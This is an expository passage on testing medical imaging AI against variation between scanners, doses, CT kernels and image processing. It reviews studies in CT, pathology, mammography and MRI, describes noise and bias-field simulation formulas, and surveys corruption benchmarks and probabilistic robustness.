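The detector also gives each finding a confidence value, which did not differ significantly between the kernels. But the comparison included only nodules found with both kernels, so it left out the most serious failure, a nodule missed completely with one of them. The kernel comparison by Mao and colleagues offers a partial check because it also counted missed nodules. The commercial program they tested found nearly as many important nodules with the sharp kernel as with the softer one.

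Soliman took about 180 scans from another public collection and simulated a lower dose, a different kernel and thicker slices, one at a time. The noise added to simulate a lower dose reduced the detector's confidence, mainly for nodules under 6 millimetres, but did not affect their measured size. The simulated kernel changed the measured size but not the confidence. The detector still rarely missed a nodule outright, so the drop in confidence is a warning sign rather than a measured loss of sensitivity, and it was found only with simulated noise.

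The simulated kernel matched the real kernel pairs poorly. It shifted diameters by about 1 millimetre, nearly four times the real effect, but altered the fine texture of the image only about an eighth as much as the real change of kernel did. Weakening the simulation until the diameters matched would therefore make the texture even less realistic. Soliman had not calibrated the simulated kernel to any particular scanner, so a calibrated one might do better. A tester should compare simulated and real changes on every output that matters before relying on the simulation.

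Kernel effects may be similar across manufacturers. Soliman compared the detector's internal values for 737 matched nodules from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners. Switching from a soft to a sharp kernel shifted these values in nearly the same direction for all four makes (cosine similarity 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical direction). This suggests that a test on one make is informative about the others, but similar internal shifts do not guarantee similar errors in diameter. All these results come from a single detector and mostly solid nodules. Fainter, partly transparent nodules may be more sensitive.

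Testers who sort archived scans by kernel should not rely on the file header alone. In a set of phantom scans that Soliman examined, classical and iterative reconstructions both had the kernel label "STANDARD".

### One slide, several scanners

A glass slide can go through any number of scanners without harm, so paired images are easier to obtain in pathology than in radiology. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. The paper notes that earlier studies usually measured accuracy on unfamiliar scanners without checking whether the answer for the same tissue changed between scanners.

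Average accuracy can stay the same across machines even when individual patients' results change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (Saillard, Dubois and colleagues, 2023) studied a program that reads stained slides of bowel cancer and predicts whether the tumour has microsatellite instability (MSI), a genetic feature that affects treatment. The program rules out MSI where it is unlikely, and the other patients go on to a laboratory test. Slides from 600 patients went through two scanners, neither of which had supplied training images. Sensitivity was 98 per cent and specificity 46 per cent on one scanner, and 96 and 47 per cent on the other.

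Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 for individual slides, a value usually called "almost perfect". Given how often the program ruled out MSI, this corresponds to a different answer on roughly 9 per cent of the slides. The change of scanner may not be the main reason for these differences. When Saillard and colleagues scanned 30 slides eight times each on one machine, a related measure of agreement was also 0.82. Rescanning on the same machine thus produced about as much disagreement as switching machines, although 30 slides are too few for a precise comparison.

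The way the network learned its features made a larger difference. Saillard and colleagues' network produced scores with a correlation of 0.98 between the two scanners. The correlation fell to 0.82 when they replaced the part that computes features with one trained on everyday photographs, and an earlier published method reached only 0.58. They suspect their network was more stable because it had learned to produce similar features for heavily altered copies of the same image. An automatic quality check had removed slides with too little tumour and sent blurred ones back for rescanning, so the results apply only to slides that passed.

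Performance was also steady across scanners in Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*. Their network outlines tumours, and they measured its accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared with the expert's outline divided by the sum of the two areas. On one set of bowel cancer slides scanned on five machines, the mean ranged from 82.9 to 84.6 per cent. For comparison, two pathologists who outlined the same breast tumours had a mean agreement of 77 per cent. The training set contained more than 20,000 images from two scanners, which may have helped. The type of specimen affected accuracy far more than the scanner did. On small fragments from early bladder tumours, the network marked no tumour in 108 of 332 images, although every image contained some.

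Many newer pathology classifiers build on a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from huge numbers of images, usually without diagnoses. Developers train a small classifier on those features. Chai and colleagues tested six such models and one conventional network on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. They scanned the same slides, eight per diagnosis, on three machines and trained a separate classifier on each scanner's images. They then tested every classifier on the same 280 slides from an Aperio scanner. Two foundation models, TITAN and UNI-v2, did well regardless of which scanner produced the training images. Three others (CONCH, Virchow and PRISM) and the conventional network lost accuracy when the training images came from a Hamamatsu or 3D-Histech scanner.

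Every model was clearly less accurate on slides stained in other hospitals, even when the scanner was the same. Chai and colleagues trained on slides from one hospital and tested on 813 slides from a collection stained at 74 institutions. Mean accuracy across the 14 diagnoses fell from 93.2 to 86.9 per cent for TITAN, from 93.9 to 84.2 per cent for UNI-v2, and from 82.1 to 46.6 per cent for the conventional network. The slides from other hospitals came from different patients, so harder cases may explain part of the drop.

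Adding 121 slides from the multi-hospital collection to the 835 used for training significantly improved accuracy on the outside slides for four of the seven models, including UNI-v2 and the conventional network. The other three, including TITAN, showed no significant change. Three of the four models that improved did slightly worse on slides from the original hospital, so a tester should test on those slides again after adding outside slides to the training set.

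*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compares images of the same specimens from seven scanners and concludes that existing foundation models have a scanner bias that makes classifiers built on them generalise less well. It proposes ScanGen, which changes the training objective to bring features of the same specimen from different scanners closer together and move features of different specimens from the same scanner apart. The paper applies ScanGen to predicting a mutation in lung cancer. Training requires paired scans, and a fair test requires further pairs that the network has not seen.

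Repeated photographs allow a similar test for skin lesions. The tester photographs a mole several times with the same phone to measure ordinary variation, then changes the phone, the lamp or the distance, one at a time. HAM10000, the public skin collection, contains several photographs of some lesions and records which ones belong together. A tester can make a first check without new patients by counting the melanomas that the network classifies as malignant in one photograph and benign in another. These pairs are less controlled than rescanned slides, because angle and magnification may change together. All photographs of a lesion must be kept together in either the training data or the test data, or the network may recognise the lesion from training.

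### A phantom at five doses

Radiation does not harm a phantom, so researchers can scan it as often as they like. Martín Asiain, Amirian and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of CT dose on AI performance*, scanned a 3D-printed model of a liver with two areas of normal tissue, two cysts, one benign knot of blood vessels and one metastasis (a tumour that has spread from elsewhere). They used 13 machines from four manufacturers and five doses from 1 to 14 milligray, almost always scanning ten times at each setting. They reconstructed each of the 649 scans two or three times, which produced 1,378 image series.

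They compared four ways of turning a region of the image into features: a standard set of 86 formulas, a small convolutional network, a larger network called SwinUNETR, and CT-FM, a foundation model trained on 148,000 CT scans. For each one, they trained a classifier at one dose and tested it at the others. The classifiers using the formulas or SwinUNETR lost accuracy, especially when trained at the highest dose and tested at the lowest. Those using the small network or CT-FM remained nearly perfect at every combination of doses.

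Feature stability did not predict this result. Martín Asiain and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if dose does not affect a feature. SwinUNETR had the most stable features, with a mean of 0.95, but its classifications got worse. The small network's mean was only 0.84, about the same as that of the formulas, yet its classifications did not get worse. A second classifier could even identify the dose from CT-FM's features in 65 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent by guessing. A network's features can change with dose without changing its diagnosis, so a tester needs to check the diagnosis itself.

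A simple remedy was to train on all five doses, and all four methods then classified the tissue almost perfectly. But the task was easy, since training and testing used the same six regions of the same object. The classifiers recognised one particular metastasis at different noise levels, and they might still miss a metastasis in another liver. Martín Asiain and colleagues also tested the four methods on CT scans of real patients, where CT-FM did best, but the task was to name organs and the scans had no recorded dose.

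### Different women on different mammography machines

The Swiss breast screening study that Blum and colleagues published in August 2026 is the clearest recent example of a difference between machines. It covered 22,673 examinations from six sites, which used three models of machine. The researchers ran the commercial program on the stored images after the women had received their results from two radiologists. They first applied the same threshold, 23, to all machines and then chose a separate one for each.

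| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers found at screening | 62 | 20 | 33 |
| Cancers found in the following year | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Sensitivity at threshold 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity at threshold 23 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
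| Device-specific threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity at that threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |
| Sensitivity of the radiologists | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

Cancers imaged on the Philips machine had a median score of 28, only slightly above the shared threshold, while those imaged on the other two machines had medians of 75 and 74. At a threshold of 23, the program missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with two each on Siemens and GE images.

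Differences between the women could have contributed to the gap, because each woman had her mammogram on only one machine, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. After adjustment for breast density, age, family history, earlier surgery and whether it was the woman's first screening, the average Philips score was still about 10 points lower than the others. The radiologists also found 94.3 per cent of the known cancers on Philips images, a higher share than on Siemens images, so the Philips cancers were not unusually hard to see.

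The study cannot show which part of the Philips imaging chain lowered the scores. Blum and colleagues suspect a lack of training data. According to an executive of the manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. But the detector or the image processing could also be responsible.

The shift in scores is well established, since it appears across thousands of mammograms. The loss of sensitivity is much less certain because it depends on 35 cancers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity is 47.8 to 80.9 per cent for Philips and 81.5 to 96.1 per cent for Siemens. GE had only 21 cancers, and its interval overlaps with both. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80 per cent to within five percentage points, a tester would need around 250 cancers per machine, or about 43,000 mammograms at this programme's cancer rate. Paired designs need far fewer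 cases because each patient serves as her own comparison.

The figures also leave out images that the program could not read. Blum and colleagues excluded 4,256 mammograms from a site whose machine was incompatible with the program for most of the study, and 485 others with technical problems or missing views. A hospital would have to count such cases because these women still need a result.

### What the device-specific thresholds repaired

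Blum and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Separate thresholds reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6 to 12.7 per cent. The number of cancers flagged rose only from 109 to 111 of 130, because the program flagged four more on Philips machines and two fewer on Siemens machines. Most of the benefit was therefore fewer false alarms on the Siemens and GE machines. On the Philips machines, the program also raised about 190 more false alarms.

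Eight cancers on Philips images remained below the new threshold, and radiologists had found all eight at screening. Changing the threshold can fully correct a shift that lowers every score by the same amount, but it cannot help if some cancers score lower than many healthy breasts. Blum and colleagues conclude that the program still performed poorly on this machine and that a screening service may have to stop using it there.

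The evidence that the program remains worse on Philips images is weaker than that conclusion suggests. With a separate threshold for the Philips machine, the program's sensitivity and specificity averaged 84.6 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for Siemens and 86.8 per cent for GE. These differences are well within the statistical uncertainty. Even so, a sensitivity of 77.1 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent for radiologists, would be reason enough not to let the program decide alone.

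The researchers also fitted and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, because they had too few cancers to split the data. This makes the results look better than they would on new patients, especially for GE, where one or two women could move the best threshold. Saillard and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of bowel cancer slides by using 30 slides with known MSI to set the threshold for each scanner and measuring performance on the remaining slides. The two thresholds were 0.2005 and 0.2020, so a shared one would have worked about as well.

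Separate thresholds can also confuse radiologists who see the raw score. A radiologist used to the Siemens machine might dismiss a score of 28 from the Philips machine, where it is typical of a cancer. Blum and colleagues report that neither the people running the screening programme nor its radiologists initially knew about the difference, although the software was licensed for all three machines.

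### Studies that found little difference

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) found stable performance in an older and much larger study, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. They ran another commercial program on 275,900 mammograms, using thresholds that came from other women's images, which is a stricter test than the Swiss one. The program's sensitivity ranged from 76.9 to 79.9 per cent and its specificity from 89.2 to 89.9 per cent across three British centres, one each with Hologic, GE and Siemens machines.

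The fourth centre, in Hungary, used machines from IMS Giotto, and the program reached 85.7 and 96.1 per cent there. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to regional differences, which is plausible because women in Hungary attend every two years instead of three and the study followed them for a shorter time, leaving fewer late cancers to count as missed. But every centre contributed images from only one manufacturer, so the study cannot separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the place. The agreement between the three British centres is stronger evidence, because it could be accidental only if differences between their populations happened to cancel out differences between their machines. It does not contradict the Swiss result, which concerns a different program and a Philips machine that the British centres did not use.

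A comparison can also find no difference because it has too few cases. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, tested one network on each of two American collections and mostly found no significant differences between scanners. But in one collection, about 91 per cent of the suspicious or malignant images came from one scanner model. Another model had only 34 such images, and a third, the only one with significantly lower sensitivity, had 19. With so few images, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the scanners are equivalent, and a significant difference may reflect a few unusual patients. A tester who wants to show equivalence should state in advance the largest acceptable loss and check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. Sharma and colleagues did this for double reading with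 the program, allowing a relative loss of at most 10 per cent, and all four centres passed.

### Making the images more alike

Harmonisation adjusts the image instead of the threshold. Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, present 1,824 mammograms from 468 patients at a hospital in Istanbul, taken on six makes of machine. To make the images more alike, they match the brightness distribution of each one to a reference. For every brightness value p in the original, the method finds the share of breast pixels at or below p, then replaces p with the value q that has the closest share in the reference:

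T(p) = the q that minimises |C_source(p) − C_reference(q)|

For example, if 70 per cent of the breast pixels in the original have a brightness of 900 or less, and 70 per cent of those in the reference have a brightness of 600 or less, then 900 becomes 600. The calculation leaves out the black background, which would otherwise dominate the result. This method preserves the order of brightness, so a spot that was brighter than its surroundings does not become darker than them.

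Pan and colleagues found that harmonisation improved the classification of both breast density and cancer. The improvement for density may be surprising, because dense breasts contain more bright tissue and harmonisation could have removed this useful information. Their charts show gains in accuracy and AUC for the best network in each task. The images taken at lower X-ray energy, which were the minority, benefited most.

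This is encouraging but does not show that the method would work on a new machine. The training and test sets drew on the same mixture of makes, and 341 of the 468 patients had their mammograms on an IMS machine. Siemens contributed four patients, GE two and Carestream one. A stronger test would leave out one manufacturer during training, then harmonise that manufacturer's images and measure performance on them alone. It would need enough cancers to support a conclusion.

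Simple normalisation can leave strong traces of an image's origin. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, processed three public mammogram collections identically, rescaling each image to the same brightness range and cropping it to the breast. A classifier still identified each image's collection almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998). These traces come from more than the scanner. One collection consists of digitised film, and only one comes from ordinary screening, while the other two contain images of women with known abnormalities.

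Because of these differences, adding images from other collections to a training set can make a classifier worse. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained a network on the screening collection, from Newfoundland and Labrador, and reached an AUC of 0.737 on test images from the same programme. Adding abnormal cases from either of the other two collections lowered the AUC to 0.644 or 0.640, and adding cases from both lowered it to 0.620. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity fell from 66 per cent to between 53 and 55 per cent. The size of the loss is uncertain because the test set contained only about 30 suspicious examinations, but all three networks trained with added cases did worse.

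The researchers attribute the drop in performance to shortcut learning. All the normal images came from Newfoundland and Labrador and every image from outside was abnormal, so the network could learn to recognise the source instead of the disease. One of their own results does not fit this explanation. They also tested the enlarged versions on sets that included abnormal images from the outside collections. A network that relied on the source should have classified those images very easily, but the AUC was only about 0.65. The drop may therefore have another cause, such as the more obvious abnormalities in the outside collections.

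Testers should still check which machines the cancers and healthy images in a test set came from. If most cancers come from one machine and most healthy images from another, the network may reach a high AUC through a shortcut, by recognising the machine. The test set should include both cancers and healthy cases from each machine, and testers should report sensitivity and specificity for each machine.

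## Simulating variation and estimating how often the answer changes

Real images from different machines cover only the settings that someone happened to use. A simulation can produce thousands of altered versions of one image with a known diagnosis, so a tester can count how often the network's answer changes. The count is useful to a hospital only if the simulated changes are similar in kind and size to those its equipment produces.

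### Formulas for common changes

In these formulas, x is the brightness of a pixel in the original image, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and x′ is its brightness in the altered version. Software sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

| Change | Formula | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | x′ = x + b | Exposure, lighting, a shifted display range |
| Contrast | x′ = m + c(x − m), with m the mean brightness | Contrast setting, strength of a stain |
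| Gamma | x′ = x^γ | The tone curve of a camera or of a vendor's software |
| Noise | x′ = x + ε, with ε random and of standard deviation σ | A lower X-ray dose, dim light |
| MRI (Rician) noise | x′ = √((x + ε₁)² + ε₂²) | A weaker magnet |
| Blur | x′ = weighted average of x and its neighbours | Movement, poor focus, a softer CT kernel |
| Bias field | x′ = x · B(a) + B(c) | Uneven coil sensitivity in MRI, uneven lighting |

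The brightness shift is a crude model of exposure. On a mammography machine, the exposure control and the vendor's software usually keep the finished image's brightness within a narrow range, so a longer exposure mainly reduces the noise. If the software also uses z-score normalisation, it removes any brightness or contrast change made by adding a constant to every pixel or multiplying by a positive factor, because the mean and standard deviation change in step with the pixels. Altering the image before this step will therefore make the network look perfectly robust, unless the cut-off has erased detail, while altering it afterwards tests images that the network would never receive in practice.

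Gamma changes contrast by different amounts in dark and bright areas. If a lesion with a brightness of 0.9 is surrounded by tissue at 0.7, a gamma of 0.3 changes these values to 0.97 and 0.90, which shrinks the difference from 0.20 to 0.07. Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022) applied such changes to brain scans in *ROOD-MRI*. One of their networks outlined white matter hyperintensities, which are bright patches of damaged tissue, and in one patient it began to miss small patches at a gamma between 0.72 and 0.58. Over five strengths of the change, its overlap with the expert outline (the Dice coefficient, from 0 to 1) fell by a weighted average of 0.22. For networks that outlined two normal structures, the hippocampus and the ventricles, the overlap fell by only 0.06 and 0.02.

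The bias field lets brightness and contrast vary across the image. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, define it as a polynomial. For the pixel in row i of n and column j of m,

B(a) = Σ a_tg · (i/n)^t · (j/m)^g

where t and g run from 0 up to the order of the field. At third order, each of the two fields has 16 coefficients. If only the constant terms remain, x′ = a·x + c, which is a plain change of contrast and brightness. With B(a) = 0.9 + 0.2·(i/n) and no added field, the image is 10 per cent darker at the top and 10 per cent brighter at the bottom.

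For MRI, the multiplied field is the more realistic part, because an uneven coil scales the signal from the body. Madaan, Sodickson and colleagues (2023) use it alone to simulate knee scans in *On Sensitivity and Robustness of Normalization Schemes to Input Distribution Shifts*. Many centres run a program that removes the bias field before analysis, so a realistic test there would cover only the unevenness that remains, which is weaker and may have a different shape.

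Blurring a finished image smooths its noise along with its anatomy, so the result looks cleaner than a real image of a moving patient. Imitating a change of CT kernel is harder still, and Soliman's simulated kernel changed nodule size more than a real kernel change did, and texture less. In MRI, movement often produces faint copies of the anatomy (ghosts) instead of a smear, because the scanner records the image as a set of spatial frequencies, one part after another. Boone and colleagues found that their network sometimes marked ghost copies of the skull as lesions, which a test with ordinary blur would not have revealed.

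MRI noise needs its own formula because the scanner records two noisy components and displays their combined magnitude, which is never negative. Where the true signal is zero, the noise raises the average brightness to about 1.25σ, so dark areas turn grey. Madaan and colleagues found that the networks most vulnerable to noise were those with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales values using averages stored during training. Replacing it with either of two other types of layer raised the AUC for knee injuries by 0.10 to 0.15 under strong noise.

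### Noise and dose

X-ray noise depends on dose because photons arrive at random. If a detector element expects N photons, the actual count varies by about √N, so the relative noise is 1/√N. The noise at any dose is therefore

σ = σ₀ × √(dose₀/dose)

Cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise, and cutting it to 5 per cent multiplies the noise by about 4.5. An archived image already contains noise of strength σ₀, and when independent noise is added, the squares of the strengths add. To imitate a fraction f of the original dose, the tester must therefore add noise of strength σ₀ × √(1/f − 1), which is 1.7σ₀ for a quarter of the dose and 4.4σ₀ for 5 per cent.

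These formulas give the amount of noise but not its pattern. A CT scanner computes each pixel from many projections, so neighbouring pixels share errors, and the noise differs between the middle of the body and its edge. Noise added independently to each pixel has a finer grain than real CT noise. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) defines an altered image as physically faithful if some raw recording, passed through the camera's processing, could have produced it. Noise added to a finished photograph may fail this test because the camera would have sharpened, smoothed and recoloured any noise in the raw recording. Oala, Aversa and colleagues recommend keeping the raw recording and rerunning the processing with other settings, and they published 1,488 raw microscope and drone images for this purpose. Their method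 varies only the processing, so it cannot imitate a different lens or sensor.

A more careful noise model helps when only finished images are available. In *Method for simulating dose reduction in digital mammography using the Anscombe transformation*, Borges, de Oliveira and colleagues (2016) scale down the mammogram's pixel values and add noise that depends on the local signal. They also account for differences between detector elements and for the detector's lower efficiency at low doses.

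Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023) checked simulated CT noise against real scans in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*. They used the "orange-man" phantom, a life-size artificial body with bones, lungs, liver and kidneys. Their network sorted CT slices into four regions of the body. They scanned one slice from each region 20 times at 25 mAs, the lowest setting on their scanner (mAs measures tube loading, and hence dose). They then subtracted the average image from each scan, leaving only the noise. For each small patch of the slice, they calculated the noise power spectrum, which describes how much of the noise is fine and how much is coarse. They filtered random numbers to match these spectra, scaled them for each dose and added them to the average image.

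They compared 1,000 simulated images of each slice with 150 new scans. At 25 mAs, the network changed its answer for the chest slice in 57.3 per cent of the real scans and 59.6 per cent of the simulated ones, usually to "abdomen and pelvis". The rates in real scans were 28.7 per cent for the legs, 18 per cent for the head and neck, and zero for the abdomen. At 200 mAs, a common setting for high-quality scans in their clinic, the rate did not exceed 1.4 per cent for any slice. Real and simulated rates did not differ significantly at either dose, although a comparison of this size could have missed a gap of up to eight percentage points for the chest.

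This is good evidence that noise added to a finished CT image can be realistic if someone has measured its pattern on the same scanner. It is weak evidence about tumours, because a network can recognise a body region from its overall size and shape, whereas noise may hide a small nodule.

Peng and colleagues also trained the same network 100 times on the same data. All 100 versions were highly accurate on ordinary images, but 14 of them changed some answers at 25 mAs. A robustness result therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested, and an updated version needs a new test even if its design and data are the same. When the researchers retrained the network with the simulated images that had caused errors, the rate for real chest scans fell from 57.3 to 15.3 per cent, and a second round reduced it to zero.

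How often noise changes a cancer classifier's answer depends on the threshold applied to its score. In *Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation*, Peters, Solomon and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial program that rates the risk of a lung nodule from 1 to 10. They ran it on scans of 196 confirmed malignant tumours at the original dose and at simulated doses of 25 and 5 per cent. The mean score fell only slightly, from 8.5 to 8.4 and then 8.2. But 13 tumours changed risk group at 25 per cent and 29 at 5 per cent, and 22 of those 29 moved to a lower group. At the lowest dose, the share of tumours flagged with a threshold of 9 fell from 58.2 to 52.0 per cent. Few tumours scored near 5, so with that threshold the share fell only from 95.9 to 94.4 per cent, a drop that chance could explain.

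The study included no benign nodules, so it cannot show how noise affects false alarms. It also simulated only one version of each scan at each dose. A tumour that changed group might do so with almost any noise of that strength or only with a rare pattern, and finding out which requires many simulated versions of the same scan.

### Choosing realistic ranges

A formula for simulating variation needs limits, such as the largest brightness shift or the lowest dose. Phantoms are best for measuring how a setting changes the image. Repeated exposures of a phantom measure the noise at each dose, and exposures under two processing settings show how the tone curve differs between them. Paired scans of patients show whether the simulated effect matches the real one in living tissue. Surveys show which settings hospitals use and how common each is.

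The best example of a survey is Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen's *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (2025), which covers British mammography. They wrote to 35 medical physics departments and received phantom images from 28, taken on 497 machines between January 2023 and February 2024. The image files record the settings. Each of the seven machine models had between two and seven software versions and between three and ten image processing settings in use.

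The Siemens machines also differed in dose. A service engineer sets each machine's dose level as a percentage of the standard for that system, and only a third of the machines used the standard. The last column below applies the square-root rule to these levels.

| Dose level | Siemens machines (of 76) | Noise relative to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100% | 5 | Above 1 |
| 100% | 25 | 1 |
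| 110–119% | 10 | 0.92–0.95 |
| 120–129% | 19 | 0.88–0.91 |
| 130–140% | 11 | 0.85–0.88 |
| 150% | 6 | 0.82 |

Except on the five machines below the standard, which all worked without the usual grid against scattered X-rays, these settings change the noise by at most 18 per cent. A test at a quarter of the dose would double the noise. That test may be useful as a safety margin, but it does not represent the ordinary differences between these machines. The counts may also help in choosing how often to draw each level, although they are counts of machines, not of the women examined on them.

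Processing settings are harder to turn into a range because each is a package of noise reduction, edge enhancement and tone curves, which can't be represented by a single gamma value. The seven Fujifilm machines had five different setups, with large differences in contrast, and one centre appeared to have its own package. The most reliable approach is to run the same raw image through every package in use. If no raw images exist, phantom images taken under each package show how large the differences are, but the software may process a phantom differently from a breast.

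Any survey goes out of date because image processing changes. Mackenzie and colleagues show two images taken five months apart on the same machine that look different because the processing had changed in between. They also note that earlier software updates have altered contrast, exposure control and the appearance of the skin edge. A tester should therefore record the date and source of every range and recheck the ranges after an update.

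### When the range is a guess

The result of a noise test can depend heavily on the strongest noise it includes. When Boone and colleagues raised the noise from 0.16 to 0.32 of the image signal, the overlap with the expert outline fell by at least half in all three tasks. A test that stopped at 0.16 would have found only a moderate loss. They explain that hardly anyone has measured how much such properties vary between sites, so they chose the strengths by eye, based on their experience of multi-centre studies. Their tests therefore don't show whether hospital scans are noisy enough to cause the larger loss.

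Some tests use a change at a particular strength because it causes errors. *MNIST-C* (2019), which presents a set of altered handwritten digits, tuned each change to expose weaknesses in existing networks while keeping the digits readable to people. This is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing networks, but a low score on such a set is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use.

A range that is too wide can also make an image unreadable. In an example in *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), a brightness factor rises from 1.1 at the mildest level to 1.9 at the most severe. If the factor multiplies every pixel's value, the most severe level turns everything above 53 per cent of full brightness pure white. On a skin photograph, this could turn both a pale lesion and the skin around it white, so the right answer would be "cannot be read".

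Ranges can also be too narrow, or leave out the change that matters. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, tested networks that distinguished melanomas from moles about as well as dermatologists did. They changed the brightness and contrast of photographs from a veterans' hospital, and rotated or mirrored them. The networks gave inconsistent answers for 16 of 101 lesions (16 per cent). The same set included 79 lesions that had been photographed several times, from different angles or at different magnifications, and the answers were inconsistent for 24 of these (30 per cent). The two groups of lesions were not identical, but the gap is a reason to photograph some lesions again before trusting a simulated rate.

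Most changes in the score were small, with a median of 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, but even a small change can alter the answer if a lesion scores close to the threshold. Across all the test sets, between 6.5 and 22 per cent of lesions received a wrong answer in at least one version of the image, although the networks had been trained on the same kinds of change.

### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark is a public set of altered images on which developers can compare networks. Most follow ImageNet-C, a set of everyday photographs with five levels of severity for each change. MedMNIST-C applies this scheme to 12 medical collections, including skin lesions, breast ultrasound and bowel tissue. Di Salvo and colleagues chose the changes for each collection from published accounts of its typical faults. For example, they added the black corners caused by the magnifying lens and the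 characters printed by the camera to the skin images, and air bubbles and stain deposits to the tissue images.

They trained five networks on the original images. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, averaged over all 12 collections.

| Network | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
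| VGG-16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% |

DenseNet-121 was slightly better than ViT-B/16 on the original images but almost 13 points worse on the altered ones. Accuracy on clean images is therefore a poor guide to robustness. Di Salvo and colleagues also report a relative error, which is a network's total error over the five levels as a percentage of AlexNet's. ViT-B/16 scored 76, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet. Because AlexNet is an old and fairly weak network, this score does not show that ViT-B/16 is good enough for patients.

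Training a network on the kinds of change used in a benchmark inflates its results. When Di Salvo and colleagues did this with another network, its average AUC rose by 9.2 percentage points. When the test used only categories of change absent from training, the gain was 4.0 points, hardly more than the 3.9 points from a general-purpose method. Readers therefore need to know whether the developer trained on the tested changes in order to interpret a robustness score.

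*ROOD-MRI* tests networks on brain scans altered in 11 ways, each at five levels of severity. Unlike most benchmarks, it gives less weight to severe changes because they are rarer in practice. Each level counts two thirds as much as the one before, so the mildest counts about five times as much as the most severe. Boone and colleagues would have preferred weights based on real frequencies. The average loss of overlap was 0.19 for the white matter lesions and 0.13 for each of the two normal structures. Training on varied images helped substantially with normal anatomy, but the networks still lacked robustness on lesions. These lesions are signs of vascular damage rather than tumours, but like tumours they vary in size, shape and position from patient to patient.

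*A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (Maron, Schlager and colleagues, 2021) provides one set of ordinary images and two altered sets. All four networks tested were susceptible to the changes.

Newer benchmarks differ in whether they use general changes or ones specific to the equipment. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces MediMeta-C, which applies the same seven changes at five levels to higher-resolution images of many kinds. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) reports that these images include mammograms with masses and with calcifications. Applying the same changes to every kind of image makes comparison easy, but some of the changes have no clear physical cause. For example, zoom blur imitates a camera moving towards its subject, which does not happen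 in mammography.

*RobustMedSAM* (2026) matches many of its 12 image changes to the imaging equipment, using Rician noise for MRI, Poisson noise for CT, and colour shifts and compression for skin images. Noise chosen this way can still be unrealistic. Poisson noise describes photon counts at the CT detector, so adding it to a finished slice leaves out the grain that reconstruction creates.

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines 12 general changes with 28 specific ones, such as metal streaks in CT and bias fields in MRI. It sets severity by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that is 1 for identical images. For each change, a program searches for the strength that brings SSIM into a target range, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe. Changes at the same level are then about equally visible by this measure, but not necessarily equally common.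 A slight bias field and a slight motion blur may have the same SSIM even if a hospital sees one every day and the other once a year.

In tests of networks that outline lesions and organs, 9 of the 15 most damaging changes were specific to one type of equipment. A benchmark with only general changes would have missed these. Outlines of brain tumours on MRI were the most stable, with an average loss of overlap of 0.019, and outlines on endoscopy images of the bowel were the least stable, at 0.050. The loss also depended on how a large network was adapted to the task. Networks adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, lost 0.048 on average, while fully retrained networks lost 0.025.

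### Probabilistic robustness

Benchmarks average over many images. For a single patient, the corresponding quantity is probabilistic robustness, the probability that the network gives the correct answer when the change is drawn at random from a stated distribution D:

R(x) = P(f(x′) = y), with x′ drawn from D

Here f(x′) is the predicted class and y is the correct one. If the classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 random versions of a mammogram, the estimate of R is 0.95. Local robustness is stricter, because a single misclassified version in the set violates it, however unlikely that version is. To count only dangerous changes, the tester replaces "f(x′) = y" with "f(x′) is not in D(y)", where D(y) is the list of dangerous alternatives to y.

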